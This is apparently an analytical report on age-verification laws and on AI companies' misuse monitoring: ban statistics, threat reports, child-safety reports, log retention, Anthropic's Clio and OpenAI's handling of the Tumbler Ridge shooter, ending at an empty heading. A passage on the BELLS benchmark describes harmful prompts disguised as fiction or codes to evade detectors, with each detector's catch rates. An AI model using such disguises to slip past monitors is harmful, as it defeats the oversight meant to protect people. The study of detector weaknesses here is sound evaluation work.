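A VPN (virtual private network) hides a user's location, so someone in Texas can appear to be in California. All the estimates in the wrong direction came from versions of the analysis that measured from the date a state passed its law, before anything had changed for users. The preregistration was imperfect because Lang and colleagues had already seen the Louisiana results and later dropped a planned placebo test. Still, it would be hard to produce such large and consistent effects by choosing a favorable method.

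Outside Louisiana, the fall in Pornhub searches mostly reflects the site's withdrawal, so it doesn't show how many people would have refused an age check. In Louisiana, where adults could still use the site, the fall was about as large as the average for all the states. This is surprising, because Louisiana's system revealed to the site only whether a visitor was over 18 and could plausibly keep the visitor anonymous. Many people may not have known or believed this, or may have found the check too much trouble.

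### What the search figures leave out

Searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48%, but the combined total fell because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. If there were 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before the law, there would be about 147 and 148 after it. The total would fall from 400 to 295, or by about 26%. Anyone who looked only at Pornhub would have concluded that the law had halved the behaviour.

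Even 26% may be too high, because the two sites had only about 40% of the market. Some of the missing users probably went to smaller sites, and the small rise in searches for "porn" is consistent with that. VPNs also distort the figures. If a Texan searches for Pornhub through a VPN server in California, Google may count the search in California, which doesn't have the law, instead of in Texas.

Search counts are also an imperfect measure of site visits and VPN use. People can reach a site through a bookmark or by typing its address, and someone who searches for "VPN" may have read about the law in the news and never install one. Lang and colleagues found that worldwide searches for the two sites followed their traffic fairly closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.81. Searches are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of a large change, but a poor guide to its exact size.

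The most serious gap is that Google's figures don't separate children from adults, even though the laws exist to protect children. In the published version of the study, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), Lang and colleagues conclude that overall consumption probably fell. That seems right, but all of the fall could have been among adults, who were entitled to visit these sites.

### Age checks in Britain

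In December 2025 Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the age-check duties, reported that visits to pornography sites from the UK had fallen by a third since July, according to MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025). Over the same period, the number of people using a VPN each day rose from about 650,000 to 1.5 million in mid-August, then settled at about 900,000 in November, according to Ofcom figures cited in Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*. A visitor who uses a VPN can appear to be abroad, so some of the missing visits may still have taken place.

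Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that daily visits fell sharply on sites that introduced checks in July 2025. Average traffic to sites without checks was broadly stable, but it grew at 10 of the 17 sites in the sample, and one went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. Ofcom also cites two American studies from 2026 that measured actual visits and found that users moved to sites without checks. Ofcom concluded that checks were working on individual sites but not yet across the sector.

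Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) used tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 to record the sites each child opened over 28 days, between October 2025 and March 2026. Both the children and their parents consented. About 8% of the children opened a pornography site at least once. Roughly half of these opened only sites with age checks, while the other half, 4% of all the children, opened at least one site without a check.

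These figures can't show how much effect the checks had. Ofcom changed how it recruited and selected children after an earlier round of tracking, so the two samples aren't comparable. Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more pornography sites in the second round. One 14-year-old boy had spent 26 minutes in the first round, all on Pornhub. In the second he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one without an age check.

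Five children are far too few to generalise from, and they were older by the second round, when one would expect more interest in pornography. But the example is useful because the researchers could follow the same people from site to site, while Pornhub's own records would have shown only the 93% drop.

The tracking also missed some activity. The children knew they were being tracked, and turning on a personal VPN on an iPhone switched the tracker off. In a separate Ofcom survey, 5% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Others may have done so but not admitted it.

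### Does friction stop casual users?

An age check could be worthwhile even if a determined teenager can bypass it, because many people give up when something becomes a nuisance. A ten-year-old who follows a link out of curiosity is unlikely to install a VPN.

The data support this argument. In the American figures, about two thirds of the lost Pornhub searches didn't reappear as searches for XVideos. In Britain, 87% of the tracked children's visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Ofcom thinks many of these children were moving from site to site looking for one that would let them in. About half of those who visited pornography sites never opened one without an age check.

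Where a site places its age check seems to affect how long children stay. Children made about as many visits to sites that showed a blank page until the visitor passed the check (1,058) as to sites that let visitors browse still images first (1,146), but they spent about twice as long on the sites with images. Some of that difference may come from what the sites offered, but a blank page does leave a child less to look at.

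The inconvenience of age checks deters heavy users less than casual ones. Among the children who visited pornography sites, 10% accounted for 78% of the time spent there. These figures exclude one child, analysed separately by Ofcom, who spent almost 16 hours in a month on sites without checks, more than all the others combined. A check that turned away every casual visitor could greatly reduce the number of children who see pornography but barely change the total time children spend on it. Which of these matters more depends on whether the main harm comes from first exposure or repeated use.

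Older teenagers also seem harder to deter. In May 2025, 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps. The figure was still 12% in December, five months after the new duties took effect, although dating apps had introduced age checks. The samples were small, with 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December, so a fall of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

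Adults bear much of the burden of age checks. On the pornography sites that Ofcom examined, an average of 65% of users who completed a check passed it. Some of those who failed were young adults, because most of the sites that estimated age from a face set the threshold above 18 to be safe. Other adults stayed away because they didn't want to hand over personal data. Nearly all the sites used outside firms for the checks, and some said they received little more than the result. This reduces what a hacker could steal from the site, but the outside firm still has to handle the face scan or identity document, and users have to trust the firm to delete it.

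Age checks also stop fewer people when alternatives are easy to find, and the same is true of identity checks at AI companies. Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit about 20,000 pornography services. When its staff searched Google for general pornographic terms in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. Enforcement can reduce the number of such sites. XVideos, which had ignored the American state laws, does check ages in Britain, and 73% of the 88 services whose providers Ofcom has investigated have introduced checks or blocked UK users. But the number of the hundred most popular sites that check ages has fallen steadily since January 2026, as sites without checks have gained visitors.

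## Account bans, threat reports and stored logs at AI companies

An AI company usually can't see where a banned user goes next, so most of what OpenAI and Anthropic publish covers events on their own systems, such as bans, appeals and child-safety reports. Their threat reports describe selected cases of misuse in detail. In some of these cases, company investigators traced the people responsible to social media, which provided rare evidence of what a ban did and did not stop.

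### Four half-years of bans at Anthropic

Anthropic's first published count, in February 2025, was 1.1 million account bans for the previous half-year. The number then fell by more than a third before rising more than sixteenfold in a year.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
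| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Ban counts measure enforcement activity, and the four counts may not cover the same kinds of ban. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy, which deals with harmful uses. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The company may have begun to count more kinds of ban, or it may only have described them better. Bulk registration also adds to the total. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

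The appeals give some information about detection. Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic does not give reasons for the reversals. It may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or heard from more innocent people.

If every ban reversed on appeal was a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. If bans on people who did not appeal were mistaken just as often, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably between the two, since spammers rarely appeal.

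### How investigators find a case

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes seven cases. Two are scams, one looks like an attempt by people in China to recruit American officials and analysts, and four are influence operations, in which people try to sway opinion while hiding who they are.

OpenAI explains what started the investigation in only one of the seven, a probably Russian account that wrote articles about African politics, where the lead came from Meta. Outside tips also led to other investigations. WhatsApp tipped off OpenAI about a Cambodian scam network, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that the company found after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group,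 the Russian mercenary organisation.

In these three cases, someone outside the company had already noticed something, so the discovery can't be credited to automated scanning. The companies' records let them find the right accounts and see what the users had been doing. This is better evidence for keeping records and searching them when there is a specific suspicion than for scanning everyone's conversations. The other six cases in OpenAI's February report may have begun with its own scanning, but the company doesn't say so.

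Anthropic has a good argument for scanning. A social network usually sees an influence operation only once its posts are circulating, whereas an AI company may see people planning it and writing the material. In one case, Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic says it stepped in before they could build a real audience.

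This may be prevention, but the timing makes it doubtful. The operators had registered the sites in mid-2025, and the report covers cases that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had probably been running for months without attracting many readers. Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to reach a genuine audience, so many of them would count in the prevention chain as attempts that would have failed anyway.

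In the hacking cases, Anthropic often banned the attackers only after they had broken into systems. One French-speaking hacker had a target list of 42 organisations, many of them linked to European politics, and got into at least 14. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The bans may have stopped further break-ins, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how many. It tries to judge how much Claude added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. These judgements help estimate what an attacker loses when banned, provided the attacker can't get similar help from another model.

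Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical misuse. The cases can't show how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches. Apart from one case of copying a model, none involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that the safeguards on those models work, that people planning misuse avoid those models, or that Anthropic missed such cases.

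### What the bans interrupted

OpenAI's February report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's hashtag and memes on several websites, and the material did not seem to come from OpenAI's models.

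OpenAI observed displacement in this case, but only because the account was still open after the refusal. If the company had banned the user in mid-October, it could have reported that it had stopped a campaign against a Japanese politician, and it might never have learned otherwise. The unit had plenty of alternatives, since the user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and experiments with Chinese models that the unit could run itself.

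The unit mainly lost an editor for its status reports when it was banned. But OpenAI also learned from the investigation how the unit worked and published what it found, which may help social networks and the unit's targets recognise its methods. The prevention chain leaves out this benefit. OpenAI can't quantify it, but it may be greater than the benefit of the ban.

In August 2026 OpenAI reported a similar case in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. The operators had built a fake research organisation, the International Burke Institute, whose website carried academic articles and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. They used ChatGPT mostly to write social media posts promoting the site. The articles did not come from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere on the internet.

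The ban therefore stopped some of the advertising but left the website, the index and the Telegram channels in place. As with the Chinese case, exposure probably did more damage than the loss of ChatGPT, because the institute depended on people believing it was real. OpenAI traced the wider operation from the social media posts, so the monitoring contributed to the exposure.

OpenAI wrote in February that people may use different AI models at different stages of their work. For example, the Russian account with the African articles asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. OpenAI (2025) reported that the Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT after earlier enforcement also used several AI tools, and that its main X account about Africa had only 172 followers.

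### A scale that measures reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The scale runs from Category 1, in which the content stayed within one community on one platform, to Category 6. In Category 3 the content has spread to several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4 it has reached the mainstream media.

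| Operation | Rating | Main use of the AI accounts |
|---|---|---|
| French agency's fake news sites | 2 | Writing and rewriting articles |
| International Burke Institute | Low 3 | Social media posts, but not the site's articles |
| Rybar, a Russian media network | High 3 | Posts, comments and translations |
| Russian articles on African politics | Low 4 | Articles and social media posts |
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | 4 | Scripts, posts and staff management |
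| Russian front organisation in Latin America | 5 | Mostly internal reports |

The last of these operations had the highest rating of any that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet in most cases OpenAI did not see its operators using ChatGPT to create campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that much of what the organisation published was original research by local staff who apparently did not know they worked for Russians. So the operation with the widest reach may have been one of those that needed ChatGPT least.

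A rating shows how far an operation had spread when it was assessed, but not whether it changed anyone's mind or how much further it would have spread without a ban. OpenAI judged that the Burke Institute campaign had reached relatively small audiences. Its posts got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. This low rating could mean that the company acted early or that the campaign would have failed anyway.

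One of Rybar's ChatGPT users asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Because the tweets came from the same batch, their reach probably depended on the accounts rather than the writing. Banning the user from ChatGPT leaves the accounts with their followers, which they would lose if X banned them.

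The impact of scams is even harder to judge. In one Cambodian romance scam, the scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Even if true, this describes what the scam earned before the ban. Estimating the ban's benefit would require knowing what the scam earned afterwards, perhaps from banks or victims' complaints.

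### Why OpenAI's child-safety reports rose

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures in the table come from the WIRED article *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
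| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The number of reports OpenAI made rose 79-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, while the number of pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces in the first period and one in the second, so the way OpenAI divided the material into reports accounts for much of the apparent growth.

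Growth in users explains another part of the increase. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier. If the number of users grew by about the same factor between the two half-years, the amount of reported content per user rose nearly sixfold. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to new products that accepted image uploads and to investment in its capacity to review cases. Both would raise the count even if users were no more likely to seek or share abuse material. Abuse may also have risen, but it isn't possible to separate its effect from the other causes using these figures.

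Between 2025 and 2026 the count rose by a further 69%. The same percentage rise in users would explain all of it, as would a moderate improvement in detection combined with slower user growth.

Anthropic's figures offer a check on one of these explanations, that new classifiers caused the rise in reports. The company reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, when it described only hash-matching. It later added classifiers, and in the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports. Hash-matching alone produced 12,614 of these, about 20 times the total from a year earlier. The comparison is rough because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, but most of the rise must have a cause other than the classifiers, such as more users, more uploads, more abuse or wider use of hash-matching.

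Changes in the law can also raise counts without an equal rise in misuse. The REPORT Act, a 2024 American law, led online platforms to report far more suspected child sex trafficking, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. NCMEC thought the new numbers were closer to the real extent of a problem that platforms had previously under-reported.

A count of reports does not show how many people or children are involved, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image, and it counts follow-up reports too. It reports requests as well as uploads, presumably including requests that ChatGPT refused. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to the police. A report could lead police to a child who is being abused, or it could repeat what they already know. Across all companies, NCMEC did not have enough information to tell how AI had been used in more than 133,000 AI-related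 reports in 2025.

### The European Union's reviews of message scanning

European lawmakers tried to require this kind of follow-up. A 2021 regulation temporarily allowed email and messaging companies to scan for child sexual abuse, despite the usual confidentiality rules. In return, the companies had to publish how much data they processed, how many cases they found and how often they made mistakes. Governments had to count the children they identified and the offenders they convicted. The European Commission then had to assess whether the scanning was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion.

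The first review, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), found too little data to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate. The Commission also saw no indication that it was disproportionate, but this is weak reassurance because showing disproportionality would require the same missing data.

In its second review, in 2025, the European Commission wrote that voluntary scanning plays a valuable role in identifying and rescuing victims, which is very plausible. Child abuse images are one of the easier kinds of misuse to evaluate, because hash-matching has few false alarms and police can record whether a report led them to a child. Yet even for this easier kind of misuse, the Commission could not judge in 2023 whether scanning was proportionate, although the law required companies and governments to supply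 data. Outsiders therefore have little hope of judging whether AI monitoring is proportionate from voluntary figures on misuse.

### How well detectors work

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested products that companies can buy or download to screen what users type into a chatbot. Its benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 harmless, borderline and harmful prompts on 11 subjects, from fraud to weapons. More than 5,000 other prompts hide their purpose, for example behind a fictional story or a simple code. The researchers compared five specialised detectors with general language models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful.

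| System | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general model) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general model) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

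(The paper's summary table labels the first two columns the other way round, but its text and its results for each subject fit the order used here.)

LLM Guard flagged most of the disguised harmful requests but almost none of the plain ones, so it seems to have learned to recognise disguises rather than harm. The best specialised detector, NeMo, relied on a general language model and flagged almost one in five harmless prompts.

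Even GPT-4's false-alarm rate of 1.5% would be far too high for it to be the only monitor on a large chatbot. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, which is an invented base rate, only about one flagged message in 170 would be harmful. GPT-4's lead also calls for some caution because the researchers used GPT-4 for the first round of labelling, although they tested it on separate data and had two people check the labels.

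One result in favour of monitoring is that the models often answered requests they had themselves classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. A separate check could have caught these requests, so monitoring could find misuse that refusal training had not stopped, at least with the models of early 2025.

Mariaccia and colleagues could not test OpenAI's and Anthropic's own monitoring systems, and wrote that nobody had published a general evaluation of them. That still appears to be true at the end of 2026. Anthropic has published its own tests of some filters that block dangerous answers, and OpenAI has released the partial comparison for its image classifier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection and user reports. But neither company's main transparency page gives the precision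 or recall of its monitoring. BELLS is a poor substitute because commercial products may perform much worse than the companies' own systems, and all the models it tested are now old.

### What stored conversations add

BELLS also judged each message separately. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* for judging a user's activity across sessions, because some misuse can't be seen in any single session.

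The best argument for keeping logs is that they let investigators compare a request with earlier ones. In the campaign against Takaichi, for example, a request to polish a status report looks fairly ordinary until an investigator compares it with the plan that ChatGPT refused two weeks earlier. A 30-day log would have been long enough for that comparison. The threat reports rarely include the age of the decisive records, so they offer little support for any particular retention period.

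OpenAI normally keeps a consumer's chats until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. Anthropic also removes deleted chats within 30 days. Under terms it announced in August 2025, it may keep data for up to five years if the user lets it train models on their chats. It may keep flagged chats for up to two years. The 30-day limit probably matters little for most people, because they never delete anything and their history goes back as far as their account.

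A court can override these limits. On 13 May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as possible evidence. The order covered free and paying consumers, including people who had deleted their chats, but not enterprise and education customers. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

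The order was unrelated to misuse, and OpenAI stored the data separately and said that only a small legal and security team could see it. For over four months, users therefore bore the risk of longer storage while the monitoring gained little or nothing. A company can't rule out this kind of function creep with a promise, since the New York Times could ask only for records that existed or that OpenAI was about to create.

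Governments also ask for stored chats. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' data and handed over data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. In the first half of 2026, these requests almost doubled, to 146, and requests for other information, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. These numbers are small for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Some of the requests may have helped to solve serious crimes, but OpenAI doesn't report what the authorities achieved with the data.

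### Clio

In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a tool the company built to find patterns across conversations without showing analysts the conversations themselves. A language model summarises each chat, leaving out names and other private details, and software groups similar summaries. Another model gives each group a title and a short description. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might then see that many people are asking for help with job applications, but not who they are or what they wrote.

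The researchers tested Clio on artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew. It reconstructed the distribution of subjects with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This result measures how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, not its recall or precision in detecting misuse. Real conversations are also probably messier than artificial ones.

Anthropic has still used Clio to find misuse, such as a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation clearly broke the rules, but the accounts stood out as a group because they used similar prompts. Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its ordinary classifiers, which had flagged harmless conversations about people's own CVs and combat in Dungeons & Dragons. Because Clio also covers unflagged conversations, it can reveal some of the misuse that the classifiers miss and appeals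 never reveal.

Clio is less intrusive than having staff read thousands of chats, but software still processes private conversations, and when Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts. Clio can find a spam network because hundreds of accounts do the same thing. It discards small groups, so it would probably miss a single person planning an attack, and Anthropic would still need a system that examines individual users to find that person.

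## Reports to the police about chatbot users: Tumbler Ridge and after

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring found a ChatGPT user whose conversations worried its staff enough that they discussed calling the police. They banned her account but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada.

Politicians and victims' lawyers now cite the case as proof that AI companies should report more of their users. The case proves that a company can detect a dangerous person without preventing any harm, but it is much harder to establish whether calling the police would have saved anyone.

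### From the ban to the attack

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence about two weeks after the attack. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers found that the user had broken the rules. They did not refer her to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral. Employees discussed alerting the Canadian police before deciding against it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

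OpenAI detected her first account, but she later used a second. The company's system for recognising banned users who return missed it, and the company found it only after her name became public.

On the day of the attack she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. She injured about two dozen others. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which was investigating the attack, confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* that OpenAI contacted it only afterwards. The German broadcaster DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

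The parties agree on these facts but disagree about how OpenAI reached its decision in June 2025. Families of seven victims sued the company in April 2026, and people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed another thirty complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. According to the September complaints, the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them.

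*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports these claims and the company's reply. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. He also denied that politics or public relations played any role. One complaint makes its claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand.

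In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral. Their recommendation matters more for judging the monitoring than who made the final decision. If these trained reviewers wanted to call the police, the monitoring worked until somebody overruled them. If they saw no imminent threat, the weakness was in the criteria or in how little the chats revealed.

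The chats might settle the question. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province. *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (The Canadian Press, 2026) covers her response in November to new details of the attacker's conversations about guns. But the reviewers, unlike anyone who reads the chats now, did not know what the user would go on to do, and they could not have seen anything she typed after the ban.

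### Whether a call would have stopped her

British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That claim is fair, but whether a call would have prevented the tragedy depends on what the police already knew and what the law allowed them to do.

The police already knew a good deal about the attacker. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), officers had gone to the home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health, and had apprehended her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. They had also seized firearms from the home a couple of years earlier, which the owner got back after petitioning a court. A report from OpenAI might still have given them new information, because the mental health calls showed that she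 was unwell, while OpenAI, according to the lawsuits, had flagged her account for gun violence and planning.

The police also had the legal power to seize firearms. Canadian officers can do this, even without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone with access to firearms is a danger to themselves or others. A judge then reviews the evidence at a hearing within 30 days and can ban the person from possessing firearms for up to five years. Since 2023, anyone with evidence of a risk, such as a relative, has also been able to ask a court for an emergency order lasting up to 30 days.

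It's less clear that the police would have found the guns used in the attack. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main firearm used at the school and did not know where it came from. It had also never seized the shotgun used at the home, which was unregistered. In September the force was still withholding details about the guns because the investigation was continuing (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*). If the attacker got the main gun in the autumn of 2025, officers searching the house that summer would not have found it, though a court order might have made it harder for her to get.

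For a referral to work, the police would have had to follow it up, have grounds to act and remove the guns she would have used, and she would have had to fail to find others over about eight months. If each of these four had a 70% chance, to pick an invented figure, the chance of all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The referral would probably have failed, but a one-in-four chance of saving eight lives would easily have justified a phone call. So OpenAI may have been wrong not to call even if the province is wrong about what the call would have achieved.

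Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP officer who specialised in firearms, thinks better police training on gun seizures and court deadlines could have prevented the deaths, according to CKPG Today's *A warning unheeded* (2026). He and the province could both be right, because if the attack depended on several failures, fixing any one of them might have stopped it. But crediting the same eight lives to both better monitoring and better police training would count them twice.

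A coroner's inquest may clarify what the police could have done. A jury of five to seven people will hear witnesses in public and recommend ways to prevent similar deaths, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. The chief coroner cannot compel OpenAI, an American company, to take part, according to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge*. He expects most businesses to cooperate. If OpenAI doesn't, the details of its decision will probably have to come out in the California courts.

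### The flags that led to nothing

The reviewers of the June 2025 flag had to decide whether to report a user who looked like all the other users with similar conversations, nearly all of whom presumably never attacked anyone. The flag is easy to see as an obvious warning now because we know this user later committed mass murder.

Suppose OpenAI's reviewers saw 2,000 comparable flagged accounts that year, again an invented number, and one belonged to a future killer. Only the rate among flagged users, one killer in 2,000, could have guided the reviewers. After the attack, the flag seems a perfect warning because the system flagged the only killer, but the reviewers could not have known which user that would be.

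Whether OpenAI should have reported the account depends heavily on how many similar accounts there were, which OpenAI has not published. If there were ten in 2025, it should have reported all ten. If there were 100,000, reporting them all would have sent the police about 270 reports a day, and the one about Tumbler Ridge might have gone unread. OpenAI could publish the number of accounts it bans for violence and the number that reviewers considered referring to the police but did not. The second number would be more useful because it counts the close decisions.

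Even those figures would need careful interpretation, because a flag is not always a false alarm when no attack follows. Some flagged users who never attacked anyone may have intended to but lost interest after the ban, or a relative may have intervened.

News coverage selects cases in the same way. The accused gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice, and the public knows about those chats because there was a shooting. If another user asked similar questions and then harmed no one, nobody wrote an article about it. Only the company's records could show how common such users are.

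Hindsight also affects what OpenAI says about its new rules. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. This is probably sincere, but any company would say the same after eight deaths. A better test would be to disguise the account's details, mix it with several hundred others flagged that month, and give them all to reviewers who don't know it is there. This would show whether the reviewers refer the account to the police, and how many of the others they refer too.

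Another problem with the old threshold was that it required danger to be imminent. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the reviewers were right, in a narrow sense, that it was not imminent. A rule that requires imminent danger works best for outbursts and badly for someone who broods for most of a year, especially if the company bans her account and can no longer see what she writes.

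### Wider criteria and more than 200 referrals

OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before O'Leary's letter. Global News asked exactly when, but had no answer when it published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The date matters because the new criteria may have been in force while the attacker was using her second account, though they would have made no difference as long as OpenAI didn't know the account was hers.

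Under the criteria OpenAI published in its April 2026 statement, the risk to others must still be imminent and credible, but users no longer have to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to conclude that there may be such a risk. Therapists in California have a duty to protect when a patient seriously threatens a reasonably identifiable victim, whereas OpenAI's reviewers can refer a user who has named no victim and whom they have never met.

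Looser criteria should catch more real plans but also produce more false alarms. The only published count, of just over 200 referrals from July to September, does not show how much of either happened. OpenAI announced it on 30 October 2026 in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) found no breakdown by outcome or place in the post. The most important missing information is an earlier figure for comparison. The new criteria may have changed a great deal if OpenAI made 20 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, but they changed very little if it made 180.

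OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, so 200 referrals is about one for every six million users. This low rate doesn't justify either reassurance about privacy or alarm about shootings, because it doesn't show whether the referrals were about people planning violence. Suppose 250 users discussed real plans for violence during the quarter. If all 200 referrals were about them, OpenAI reported 80% of the planners and nobody else. If only two were, it missed 248 planners and reported 198 people who were planning nothing.

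OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. Its monthly rate of referrals to the police was about 14 times the monthly rate of these requests, although the periods differ. Because OpenAI initiates the referrals, they may tell the police something they did not already know. The referrals could therefore make a unique contribution, but the police would have to say how often they did.

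OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It is supposed to address how effective the company's safeguards are and include anonymised examples and relevant data. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular statistic, such as referrals by country or the number of bans, so the company will decide what counts as a meaningful finding.

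The October post also announced milder measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even where the information is available elsewhere, and will give teenagers less practical information about weapons. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. If these measures work, some people whom OpenAI would otherwise have referred to the police may never reach that point. The measures would also make it harder to tell what the referrals achieve, because OpenAI is changing several things at once.

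### Two arrests

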